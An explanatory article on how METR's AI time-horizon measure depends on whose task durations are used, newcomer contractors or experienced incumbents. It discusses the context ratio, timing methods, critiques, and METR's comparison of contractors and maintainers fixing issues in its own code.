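# Newcomers' times and experienced workers' times as measures of task duration in AI benchmarks

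## Task duration and the worker it is measured on

The time horizon measures an AI system's ability in hours of human work. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has kept a public chart of horizons since. The measure could also help estimate which parts of real jobs AI could take over, by checking whether each part takes a worker less time than the horizon. But this comparison only works if both times come from the same kind of worker, and mostly they don't. METR gets its times largely from skilled contractors seeing a task for the first time. The people who hold a job have usually done its tasks many times, in a setting they know, and can be several times faster.

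### Why human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A score of 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on another. Tests also saturate quickly. Once every new system gets nearly full marks, a test no longer separates good systems from better ones, so no single test could compare GPT-2, released in 2019, with the systems of 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different tasks on one scale. One of the shortest of the 170 tasks in their suite is picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a trading back-test to run on a graphics processor takes 8 hours.

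To place an AI system on this scale, METR pays people with relevant skills (baseliners) to attempt the tasks under timing, runs the AI system on the same tasks several times each, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, normally the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times, and p is the predicted probability that the AI system succeeds. The fit estimates a time horizon, h, for each system, and a slope, β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, p depends on h and t only through their ratio.

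Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A one-hour task is half the horizon, so the bracket is 1, and σ(0.6) gives a 65% chance of success. For a four-hour task, the bracket is −1 and the chance is 35%. The chance is 80% for a task of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Similarly, the real systems that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

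The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though it is often misread as how long an AI system works on its own. The system usually finishes much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not, as is also often assumed, the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

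### Skill, context and repetition

Task duration, t, depends on the worker as well as the task. At least three distinct factors can make one person faster than another.

Skill is general ability in a field and, unlike context, carries over to a new employer. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use to complete a task, but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Their example is a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer, the developer responsible for its code, may guess the cause from past bugs in it and find the faulty lines quickly because the code is familiar. The maintainer may also know enough about the organisation's priorities to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. An equally good programmer from outside has to work all of this out or do without it.

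Having done the same task before also makes a worker faster. A payroll clerk closing the same monthly accounts for the fortieth time would be faster than an equally able colleague who knows the company just as well but is doing it for the first time. This matters little for a bug, which someone fixes once, but a great deal for ordinary jobs, where much of the work recurs every day or every week.

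Kwa and colleagues note that METR's baseliners have much less context than average employees, which lengthens their measured times, but are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them. One of the paper's main authors adds, in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would beat the baseliners' times. A difference in speed between two groups therefore does not by itself show which of the three causes produced it.

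Newcomer time is how long a task takes a skilled person with little or no context for it. Incumbent time is how long the same task takes someone who already does that work in that setting. The context ratio, k, is newcomer time divided by incumbent time. If a contractor needs 80 minutes for what an employee does in 20, k is 4. Ideally the two people would be equally skilled, so that k reflected only context and repetition. The two are rarely equally skilled in real comparisons, so a measured k usually also includes some unknown difference in skill.

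It makes sense for METR to time newcomers, because an AI agent starts a test task with written instructions, a set of tools and no memory of the organisation, much like a contractor given the same instructions and tools. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours, and it expects its figures to overestimate the time experts need for equivalent work in their own jobs. It also acknowledges that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work.

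### Newcomer hours and incumbent hours

The size of the resulting error takes one line of algebra. Let H be a horizon in newcomer hours. If a task takes an incumbent a time s, it takes a newcomer k·s, and it is the newcomer's time that belongs in the formula:

p = σ(β · (log H − log(k·s))) = σ(β · (log(H/k) − log s))

The chance of success is therefore one half when s equals H/k, so a horizon of H newcomer hours corresponds to only about H/k hours of an employee's work. For the illustrative system above, with a k of 4, the two-hour horizon corresponds to 30 minutes of an employee's work. A task that employees finish in an hour takes a newcomer four hours, so the system has a 35% chance of success on it. Someone who mistook the employees' time for a newcomer's would put the chance at 65%.

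Ratios of this size are plausible, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on a handful of issues from METR's own code. The horizons are now long enough for the correction to change their practical meaning. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set still scores difficulty by human time, and adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. Forty newcomer hours are eight incumbent hours if k is 5, and a little over two if k is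 18. However, there is reason to doubt that ratios measured on short tasks carry over to week-long ones.

### O*NET and its missing durations

For the real-job side of the comparison, most researchers use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. Each entry includes a short description of the task, whether it is core or supplemental to the occupation, and the number of job holders who supplied information on it, but not how long the task takes. The companion file, O*NET's *Task Ratings*, covers 911 occupations and rates tasks on importance, relevance and frequency. The frequency ratings can show that workers do a task several times a day, for example, but none of the three scales measures how long it takes.

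*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that other public datasets don't give the time for a single instance of a task either. O*NET's tasks are broad. One is to write fiction or nonfiction prose, and an instance of it might be writing the third chapter of a particular novel. A time horizon concerns the duration of instances, so anyone who wants to apply time horizons to O*NET's tasks has to get durations from another source.

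Some researchers have asked a language model for task durations directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that answer too opaque and asked a model only which of two tasks takes a typical worker longer. They then solved for durations that fit these rankings and that, multiplied by how often workers do each task, add up to a normal working day. They wanted to estimate how workers divide their time, not to apply time horizons. Because the task frequencies and the working day are those of people who hold the job, the resulting durations are estimates of incumbents' times. It is harder to know whose time a duration represents when it comes straight from a prompt, because that depends on which worker the prompt described, if any.

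### A constant factor or a distortion

Newcomers' times could mislead in two ways, which call for different remedies. The times may all be too long by about the same factor, or they may put tasks in the wrong order of difficulty or space them wrongly along the scale.

A constant factor k is the milder fault because it divides every horizon by k without changing the growth rate. The horizon in incumbent hours follows the same curve, delayed by log₂ k doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the current rate in Faisal's report, the delay is about eight months for a k of 5 and about fifteen for a k of 18. Kwa and colleagues made the same point with older figures. They extrapolated that horizons would take 4.8 years to grow from 39 minutes to one working month. Halving the starting horizon added only 0.6 years, whereas doubling the time per doubling added another 4.8. *Robustness check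 of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found a similar contrast in METR's data. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. These results are reassuring for someone forecasting a trend, but they don't help someone who wants to know which of a bookkeeper's tasks today's systems can do, because that depends on the level of the horizon.

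A distortion is worse, because dividing every time by the same number doesn't correct it. Take two invented tasks. The first takes an incumbent 5 minutes and a newcomer 80, because nearly all the work is finding where to look. The second is plain drafting, which takes the incumbent 50 minutes and the newcomer 60. Their context ratios are 16 and 1.2. Someone who had only the incumbent times and multiplied both by a middling ratio of 4 would get 20 and 200 minutes, and conclude that the drafting should be far harder for AI. By newcomer time, the drafting is the easier task. Newcomer time can also mislead. If a contractor spends an hour learning a tool that the AI system can already use because of its training, that hour adds to t without making the task any harder for the AI.

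Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well newcomers' times track difficulty for AI, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relation from the data. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole suite, and the relation was close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) had thought it fairly unlikely that letting difficulty depart from baseliner time would push estimates outside its published error margins, but this happened for some systems with horizons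 of 2 to 15 minutes. Those systems are now old, and the flat stretch matters less for current ones. Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, which is more worrying for a mapping to jobs.

Nguyen and Fithian also assumed that the human times mean the same thing from task to task. If context matters more on some tasks than on others, that assumption is wrong, at least when the times are used to estimate what the work costs an employer. The ratio of newcomer time to incumbent time, k, may well change with task length. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* expects that already having the context would save only a factor of 2 to 4, or almost nothing, on a month-long task. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since a newcomer who has a month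 can pick up much of the context along the way. Suppose k is 10 for one-hour tasks and 2 for 160-hour tasks, both measured in newcomer time. When the horizon grows 160-fold in newcomer hours, it grows 800-fold in incumbent hours, from 6 minutes to 80 hours. The correction would then change the speed of the trend as well as its level.

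## How METR times contractors and turns their times into task lengths

One of METR's tasks is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the person has to infer them from example files. METR puts the human time for this task at 56 minutes. For such figures, it times several contractors, discards the times of those who fail and averages the rest. Each of these choices makes the result longer or shorter than another reasonable choice would.

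### From timed attempts to a single length

The script task belongs to HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST supplies most of the tasks that take people longer than a minute. The contractors who attempt them have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph*, which draws on METR's own description of HCAST, adds that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. In total, 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, or about four each.

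Contractors work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and pays one bonus for success and another for beating everyone else's time. It records their screens and audio, and checks the recordings for cheating. A program scores the result, and a contractor succeeds by reaching a target score. METR later uses the same target for the AI agents.

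METR then drops failed attempts and those that broke the rules, such as by using AI tools. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, roughly three per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the remaining times. If three contractors succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, METR multiplies the times and takes the cube root, which gives 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. People are about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it, so the slow times pull an ordinary average upwards. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better.

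Two smaller groups of tasks, RE-Bench and SWAA, get their lengths in other ways.

| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the original suite | 97 | 7 | 66 |
| Tasks in the January 2026 suite | 157 | 5 | 66 |
| Human time per task | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours | 1 to 30 seconds |
| Who attempts them | Contractors | Contractors | METR employees |
| Where the length comes from | Successful times, or an estimate | Fixed in advance | Successful times |

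RE-Bench consists of research problems in machine learning, such as making a training script run faster. METR gave contractors eight hours to score as high as they could, then used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the passing score for AI agents. Every RE-Bench task therefore counts as eight hours long, even if a good engineer could reach the passing score in five. METR let these contractors use AI tools, which may have raised the passing score.

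SWAA, short for software atomic actions, covers single steps such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Three or four METR employees did each task in a web app built for the purpose, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is longer than some of the tasks take. Timing starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they answer, whereas HCAST times include reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in AI success rates between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, at a task length of about a minute, though the two groups differ in the kind of task as well as in how they were timed.

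### Lengths that nobody measured

If no contractor succeeded at a task, or METR never asked one to try, a researcher estimates its length from staff test runs and similar tasks, sometimes with an expert's help. In the original suite, 21 of 169 tasks had only an estimate. METR's July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, gives the count as about 24 of 170.

The share of tasks whose length is only an expert's estimate has since grown. In January 2026 METR (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share in the enlarged suite at 29%. Since employees timed all the SWAA tasks, estimates make up about two-fifths of the non-SWAA tasks. They are most common among the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the enlarged suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

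Cost is an obvious reason. At the $50 to $100 an hour that Witkin reports, three attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses. Contractors fail more than half the time on many of the longer tasks, so three successful attempts could easily cost twice that.

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR compared estimated task lengths with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, compared with a factor of 3 for a single timed attempt, so an estimate is only a little less accurate than one person's time. Several attempts together are more accurate because their chance errors partly cancel. Under the note's assumptions, the factor for four attempts would be about 1.6.

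Errors of this size probably make the longest task lengths too long, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Alexander Barry, who wrote the note, tried two corrections. Capping every length at eight hours lowered the horizons of recent systems by 10–15%. A simulation meant to remove all the noise lowered the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading system, by 25–40%, but Barry considers this result very uncertain.

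### What lengthens and shortens the times

The contractors' lack of context lengthens their times, while their high skill shortens them. METR limits the effect of missing context by choosing tasks that need little of it. It did not choose the issues from its own code this way, and the contractors were many times slower on them than the maintainers. HCAST contractors also sometimes got tasks that only loosely matched their expertise, which would lengthen their times further. METR therefore advises reading its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

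Dropping failed attempts shortens the times. Suppose one contractor finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after four. METR records two hours, although the other two attempts suggest that the task often takes more than four. Kwa and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up, and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

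Even so, Thomas Kwa accepts in a January 2026 note for METR that task length estimates would rise if a failed attempt of X hours were treated as evidence that the task takes more than X hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, time horizons rose by 28–47%. METR makes a similar correction for some other benchmarks. On OSWorld, which tests operating a computer through its screen, people succeed 72% of the time, so METR divides their times by 0.72, which raises the task lengths by 38%. It doesn't correct its own suite, for the reasons Kwa and colleagues described.

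The failures also affect whose times METR measures. Kwa and colleagues applied the horizon formula to the contractors as if they were an AI system and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. One might have expected about eight hours, since METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider 1.5 hours artificially low, again because of the incentive to give up. Whatever the cause, the recorded times for tasks much longer than 1.5 hours usually come from a minority of contractors, who were probably more skilled or better matched to the task than the typical contractor whose time is recorded for a ten-minute task.

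The choice of average matters less. Kwa's note estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than the geometric means METR uses. The difference doesn't distort comparisons between AI systems, provided METR always averages in the same way. The ordinary average is better for estimating how many hours of labour a task takes, because an employer pays for slow attempts as well as fast ones.

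Missing context is a much larger problem than these conventions when comparing the lengths with employees' times, because it can change the lengths several-fold, while the conventions change them by tens of per cent.

### Reading time on short tasks

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how contractors spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. The sample is small and the range is wide, but even a few minutes of overhead matter a great deal on tasks this short.

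If two tasks need 2 and 10 minutes of work, and each also takes 4 minutes to read, their measured times are 6 and 14 minutes. The second task involves five times as much work, but its measured time is only 2.3 times as long. When the work takes w and the reading takes r, 1% more work lengthens the measured time by w/(w + r) per cent. With 4 minutes of reading, that is 0.33% for a task with 2 minutes of work and 0.98% for one with four hours.

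Reading time also inflates the context ratio. An employee who was no better at the work but didn't need the instructions would finish the first task three times as fast as the contractor and the second 1.4 times as fast. Part of a high ratio on short tasks may come from the time contractors spend reading the test's instructions.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, from 2 to 30 minutes, covers the same part of the scale. They inferred each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, using item-response theory, a set of methods for working out the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of the people who answer them. In their main model, a system of ability α solves a task of difficulty θ with probability p, where

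log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·θ

A task's difficulty θ is the sum of a curve in the logarithm of human time, a deviation for the individual task, and a deviation for its family of similar tasks. The curve can bend but can't fall. Where it is flat, human time barely predicts how hard AI systems find a task. On tasks held out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's model beat a version of METR's straight-line formula on all 12 measures they used.

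Reading overhead is one possible cause. Nguyen and Fithian didn't test it, since they assumed that METR had measured the human times well. A constant overhead wouldn't be enough to explain the result, because it would put tasks with very different amounts of work into a narrow range of times, and difficulty should then rise faster across that range than elsewhere. Overhead could flatten the curve only if it varied between tasks. Suppose one task takes 10 minutes to read and 2 to do, and another takes 2 to read and 8 to do. The first has the longer measured time, although the second involves four times as much work. With enough tasks like these, measured time would correlate only weakly with the amount of work.

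The wide range in METR's recordings is consistent with this explanation. Kwa and colleagues also saw contractors spend over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. An AI system that learned this information in training can skip that step.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results raises doubts about whether to take METR's hours literally. They rescaled the ability scores, α, which are not in units of time, to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. The two researchers suggest that METR's formula may in effect be estimating a general ability score. This is no problem for ranking AI systems, but comparing the horizons with the tasks in a job only works if an hour on the chart is an hour of someone's work.

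### Witkin's critique

Witkin goes much further, arguing that METR's chart supports no meaningful conclusions. Witkin mainly objects that METR generalises to "humans" from about three people per task, who came from one social network, had little relevant context and earned more the longer they took. METR gave no comment before publication, and METR's *Notes*, an index of its informal research notes, lists no reply to Witkin by name. Kwa's January note responds to general criticism of the method and addresses some of the same points.

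The objection to hourly pay is weaker than it looks. Suppose three contractors on $80 an hour finish a task in one, two and three hours. By Witkin's account, everyone who succeeds gets a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time, here $80, and the fastest also gets the full rate times the average time, here $160. Including hourly pay, the three earn $320, $240 and $320. Witkin is right that someone with no hope of being fastest earns more on the task by taking longer. But the three contractors' earnings per hour are $320, $120 and about $107, so a contractor who has another task to go to does better by finishing. Kwa and colleagues describe this incentive and blame it for some of the early exits. It is hard to know which effect was stronger without paying a comparable group differently.

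Recruiting through acquaintances is a fair criticism, but it probably doesn't make the times too long, because engineers in the professional networks of METR's staff are likely to be faster than average. The small number of attempts per task is a separate problem, because METR's published error margins treat every task length as exact. Witkin expected the uncertainty in the human times to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the error margins on the horizons widened by 14%. That estimate accounts for chance differences between contractors, but not for any bias they all share.

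Witkin's most important argument is that the errors vary with task length, so they could distort the growth rate of the horizons as well as their level. Witkin expects specialists to be much faster than METR's contractors on long tasks but only slightly faster on very short ones, where there is little time to save. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and progress would be slower. Kwa counters in a note that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the doubling time.

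A rough calculation mostly supports Kwa over the full period. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the estimated lengths were five times too long for the longest tasks and right for the shortest, the true span would be 11 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become eight and a half. The same error matters more over a shorter period. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours are 7.5 doublings apart, and if the whole error arose between them, the doubling time would be about 45% longer. Kwa's note also includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longer tasks have no measured times, a systematic error in the estimates could have misled METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

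However, it isn't clear that long tasks are inflated more than short ones. Reading time inflates short tasks most, which would make the true range of task lengths wider than METR's and progress faster. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, which would make METR's times for long tasks too short. This could change the doubling time, but testing it requires data that METR has not published. For now, Witkin's evidence casts more doubt on the level of the horizons than on their trend.

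### The top of the scale

METR's suite also has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest systems reliably. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called even the enlarged version nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. None of the 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and if a system fails too few tasks, the upper part of that system's curve is largely guesswork.

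The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. Tasks like this resemble much office work better than HCAST's do, but whether a contractor or an AI system succeeds at them depends on the scorer's judgement.

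Faisal reports week-long tasks for GPT-6 Astra, well beyond the 16 hours that the previous suite could support. This result therefore depends on the new tasks, whose human durations Newsroom America describes as estimates. METR's advice to think of a new hire is also harder to apply to tasks this long, because a new hire picks up context during the week. If METR estimated a task's length without timing anyone, the estimate depends on what kind of worker the estimator had in mind.

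## Contractors and maintainers fixing the same issues at METR

A small experiment on METR's own code provides the most direct measurement of the context ratio. METR's staff and outside contractors did the same programming jobs, and the contractors took about 12 times as long on average. METR also gave the jobs to three AI systems to see whether the staff's or the contractors' times better predicted AI success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report the details in an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the earlier version of their time horizon paper.

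### Six tasks from METR's own code

METR took five recent issues (bug reports or requested changes) from an internal code repository that its staff maintain. The staff had to resolve these anyway, and the AI systems could not have seen the solutions in training. Judging by their labels, the issues concerned the code that calculates time horizons. One described two unrelated pieces of work, so METR split it, making six tasks in total.

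Kwa and colleagues reproduce two of the issues. Issue 1 is mostly an error message from a step that draws charts, which failed because a file or folder didn't exist. Issue 8 is titled "Reweighting in bootstrapping", and its one-sentence description is that the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs. (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times.) A maintainer knows which part of the code this refers to and what the weights should be, while an outsider has to work out both.

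Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would when deciding whether to merge a colleague's work into the code. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite. METR also tried contractors as graders, but their grades were less consistent, with correlations of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers.

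The table gives the times in minutes and each AI system's average grade. The averages cover five or six runs per system, except on issue 11, which each system attempted 8 to 12 times.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
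| 9, first part | 235 | no time | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 1 | 13.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 | no time | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

### An average ratio of about 12

The geometric mean of the four ratios is (16.2 × 5.65 × 13.8 × 18.6)^(1/4), or about 12.4. This is a lower bound for these four attempts, because the contractor's solution to issue 8 still wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes. Another hour of work on it would have raised the average to nearly 14. The three issues that contractors finished to a mergeable standard have an average ratio of 16.

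The average ratio is uncertain because it comes from only four pairs. If these issues were a random sample of similar ones, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 29. The times are also rough. Three of the four maintainer times are exactly 5 minutes, which suggests rounding. The average ratio would be 18 if those three issues took 3 minutes each, and just under 9 if they took 8. Each issue has only one contractor time, and a single attempt can easily be off by a factor of two or three.

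Some other faults have a limited effect on the result. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly altered version, but leaving that pair out only lowers the average to 11.9. The contractors' times may include several minutes of reading instructions, but the ratio is still 11 after subtracting ten minutes from each time.

A more serious objection is that the maintainers are an extreme case of experienced workers. They knew the code very well, and whoever wrote an issue had probably started diagnosing it before the timing began. They may also have been better programmers than the contractors. Many employees work on code that other people wrote and remember only parts of it, so their advantage over a newcomer is probably smaller than a factor of 12.

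The ratio also comes from very short jobs. The longest task, the first part of issue 9, took a maintainer almost four hours, and METR reports no contractor time for it. At a ratio of 12, a contractor would have needed 47 hours, which is probably too long because other evidence suggests that the gap narrows on longer tasks. Using the ratio for tasks that take a maintainer much more than 20 minutes would be unwise.

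### Which times predict AI success

The three AI systems date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, so their grades are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison between the two groups' times still matters because it is METR's main evidence that horizons correspond to newcomers' hours. Kwa and colleagues compared the grades with the systems' success rates on suite tasks of similar length. They found that maintainers' times predicted the grades poorly, while contractors' times were "not inconsistent" with them.

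A rough calculation with the horizon formula supports this. On METR's main suite, GPT-4o had a 50% horizon of 9 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 minutes and o1 39 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, o1 should have an 86% chance of success on a 5-minute task and a 32% chance on a 93-minute one. Averaged over the three systems and the four issues for which both times are available, the predicted success rate is 71% using the maintainers' times and 25% using the contractors'. The actual average grade was 0.30. Grades include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates, but this is much closer to the prediction from the contractors' times.

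However, the contractors' times predict only the overall success rate correctly. They are all between 69 and 113 minutes, so they predict success rates of 21–28% on every issue. The systems' actual average grades were 0.56 on issue 1, 0.62 on the second part of issue 9, and almost 0 on issues 8 and 11. Maintainers' times were no better at separating the issues the systems did well on from those they did badly on, since issue 1, the second part of issue 9, and issue 11 all took maintainers 5 minutes.

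The most striking case is issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files and which the maintainers found the easiest. In 31 runs, no AI system produced a solution that the maintainers could merge. GPT-4o's average of 0.02 corresponds to a single grade of 0.25 in 12 runs. The formula predicts about 23 successes if the task length is the maintainers' 5 minutes, and about 7 if it is the contractor's 93 minutes. Kwa and colleagues point out that one wouldn't expect these systems to complete a 93-minute task consistently. But they never completed this one, so it was harder than even the contractor's time suggests.

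The 31 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that fails an issue once for lack of some knowledge will probably fail it again for the same reason. It would be safer to count them as three failures, one for each system, and even those three may share a cause. The results on issue 11 are hard to reconcile with a length of 5 minutes, but they are only weak evidence that 93 minutes is right.

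Maintainers grade more strictly than the programs that score METR's main suite, but this probably didn't halve the results here. A March 2026 note in METR's list of informal research found that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. If strict grading had had the same effect here, automatic scoring would have given an average of about 0.6, which is closer to the prediction from the maintainers' times. But on issues 8 and 11, all but one of the 46 runs got a 0, the grade for wrong solutions, whereas a working solution with untidy code would usually have earned at least 0.25.

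So METR's conclusion about the level holds up reasonably well for these issues. Dividing o1's 39 minutes by 12.4 gives about 3 minutes of a maintainer's work, which fits o1's mixed record on 5-minute issues. Dividing by 12.4 would be wrong for jobs that depend less on context, where experienced workers probably have a much smaller advantage.

### Slow for different reasons

The AI systems and the contractors both did badly compared with the maintainers, but for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools and methods that the code relied on. Kwa and colleagues quote questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program that tracks data files and reruns the steps of an analysis) and "what is bootstrapping again?" The AI systems consistently knew such things but struggled with the wider codebase, where a change in one place has to fit code in many others.

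This would explain why issues with similar contractor times had such different results. The AI systems could reliably add a missing step that creates a folder, which is a repair confined to one stage of the analysis. When comments are needed in ten files, each comment is simple, but writing them well requires some understanding of what each file is for. A contractor can gain that understanding in an hour and a half of reading, but the AI systems of 2024 apparently couldn't or didn't try.

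Newcomer time may therefore have matched AI difficulty partly because the contractors' trouble with the tools happened to be similar in size, on average, to the AI systems' trouble with the codebase. This may not hold in another codebase or occupation. Contractors' times would overstate the difficulty for AI in a job with obscure tools but simple, self-contained tasks, and understate it in a job where the tools are familiar but the work depends on knowing how the parts fit together.

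METR treats missing tool knowledge inconsistently, too. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan (2026), in *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that when a contractor fails because they have never used a particular tool, the failure is poor evidence that the task is difficult. But when a contractor spends half an hour learning the tool and then succeeds, that half hour counts toward the task's time. METR could try to subtract such time using its screen recordings, but someone would have to judge which minutes to remove.

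### Reviewing takes less context than fixing

METR also timed the grading, in which contractors took an average of 8 minutes to review a solution and maintainers 3.5, a ratio of 2.3. Working on the same code, the two groups were much closer in speed at judging solutions than at producing them. Graders saw several solutions to each issue, so contractors may have got quicker after the first. Their reviews were also less consistent, and they might have needed longer to match the maintainers' quality. Even so, the difference between 2.3 for grading and 12 for producing solutions is large enough to suggest that a single context ratio doesn't apply to all of a software developer's work.

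The review times also show why incumbents' hours matter for the economics of automation, even if newcomers' hours are better at predicting AI success. Suppose a maintainer reviews one AI solution and, if it isn't good enough, fixes the issue without AI. The review takes 3.5 minutes either way, and a successful solution saves the time of the fix. For a 5-minute issue, the maintainer saves time on average only if the AI system succeeds more than 70% of the time. For a 20-minute issue, the threshold is 18%. Using the contractor's 81 minutes for issue 1 and the contractors' 8-minute reviews would put it at only 10%. These thresholds ignore the cost of running the AI system, and the 70% figure is probably too high because easier issues were generally quicker to review.

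### Whether METR measured the wrong people

The pseudonymous blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, thinks METR should have drawn a much stronger conclusion from this experiment. If horizons only match the work of people with little context, and most software development depends heavily on context, then METR is measuring the wrong thing. Predicting when AI will automate programming jobs would require comparing AI with the people who hold those jobs. The blogger thinks METR's practice of choosing tasks that need little context doesn't help, because it makes the comparison fairer by making the tasks less like real work. The blogger proposes a new suite of tasks that need as much context as an average software job, with baseliners who already have that context.

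METR's stated aim gives some support to using the maintainers' times. Rein told Filan that METR wants a direct connection between horizons and the real world, so it looks for baseliners who would naturally do such tasks. The maintainers are the people who would naturally fix an issue in METR's code. By that standard, the contractors' times are the wrong ones for these issues, however well they predict AI success.

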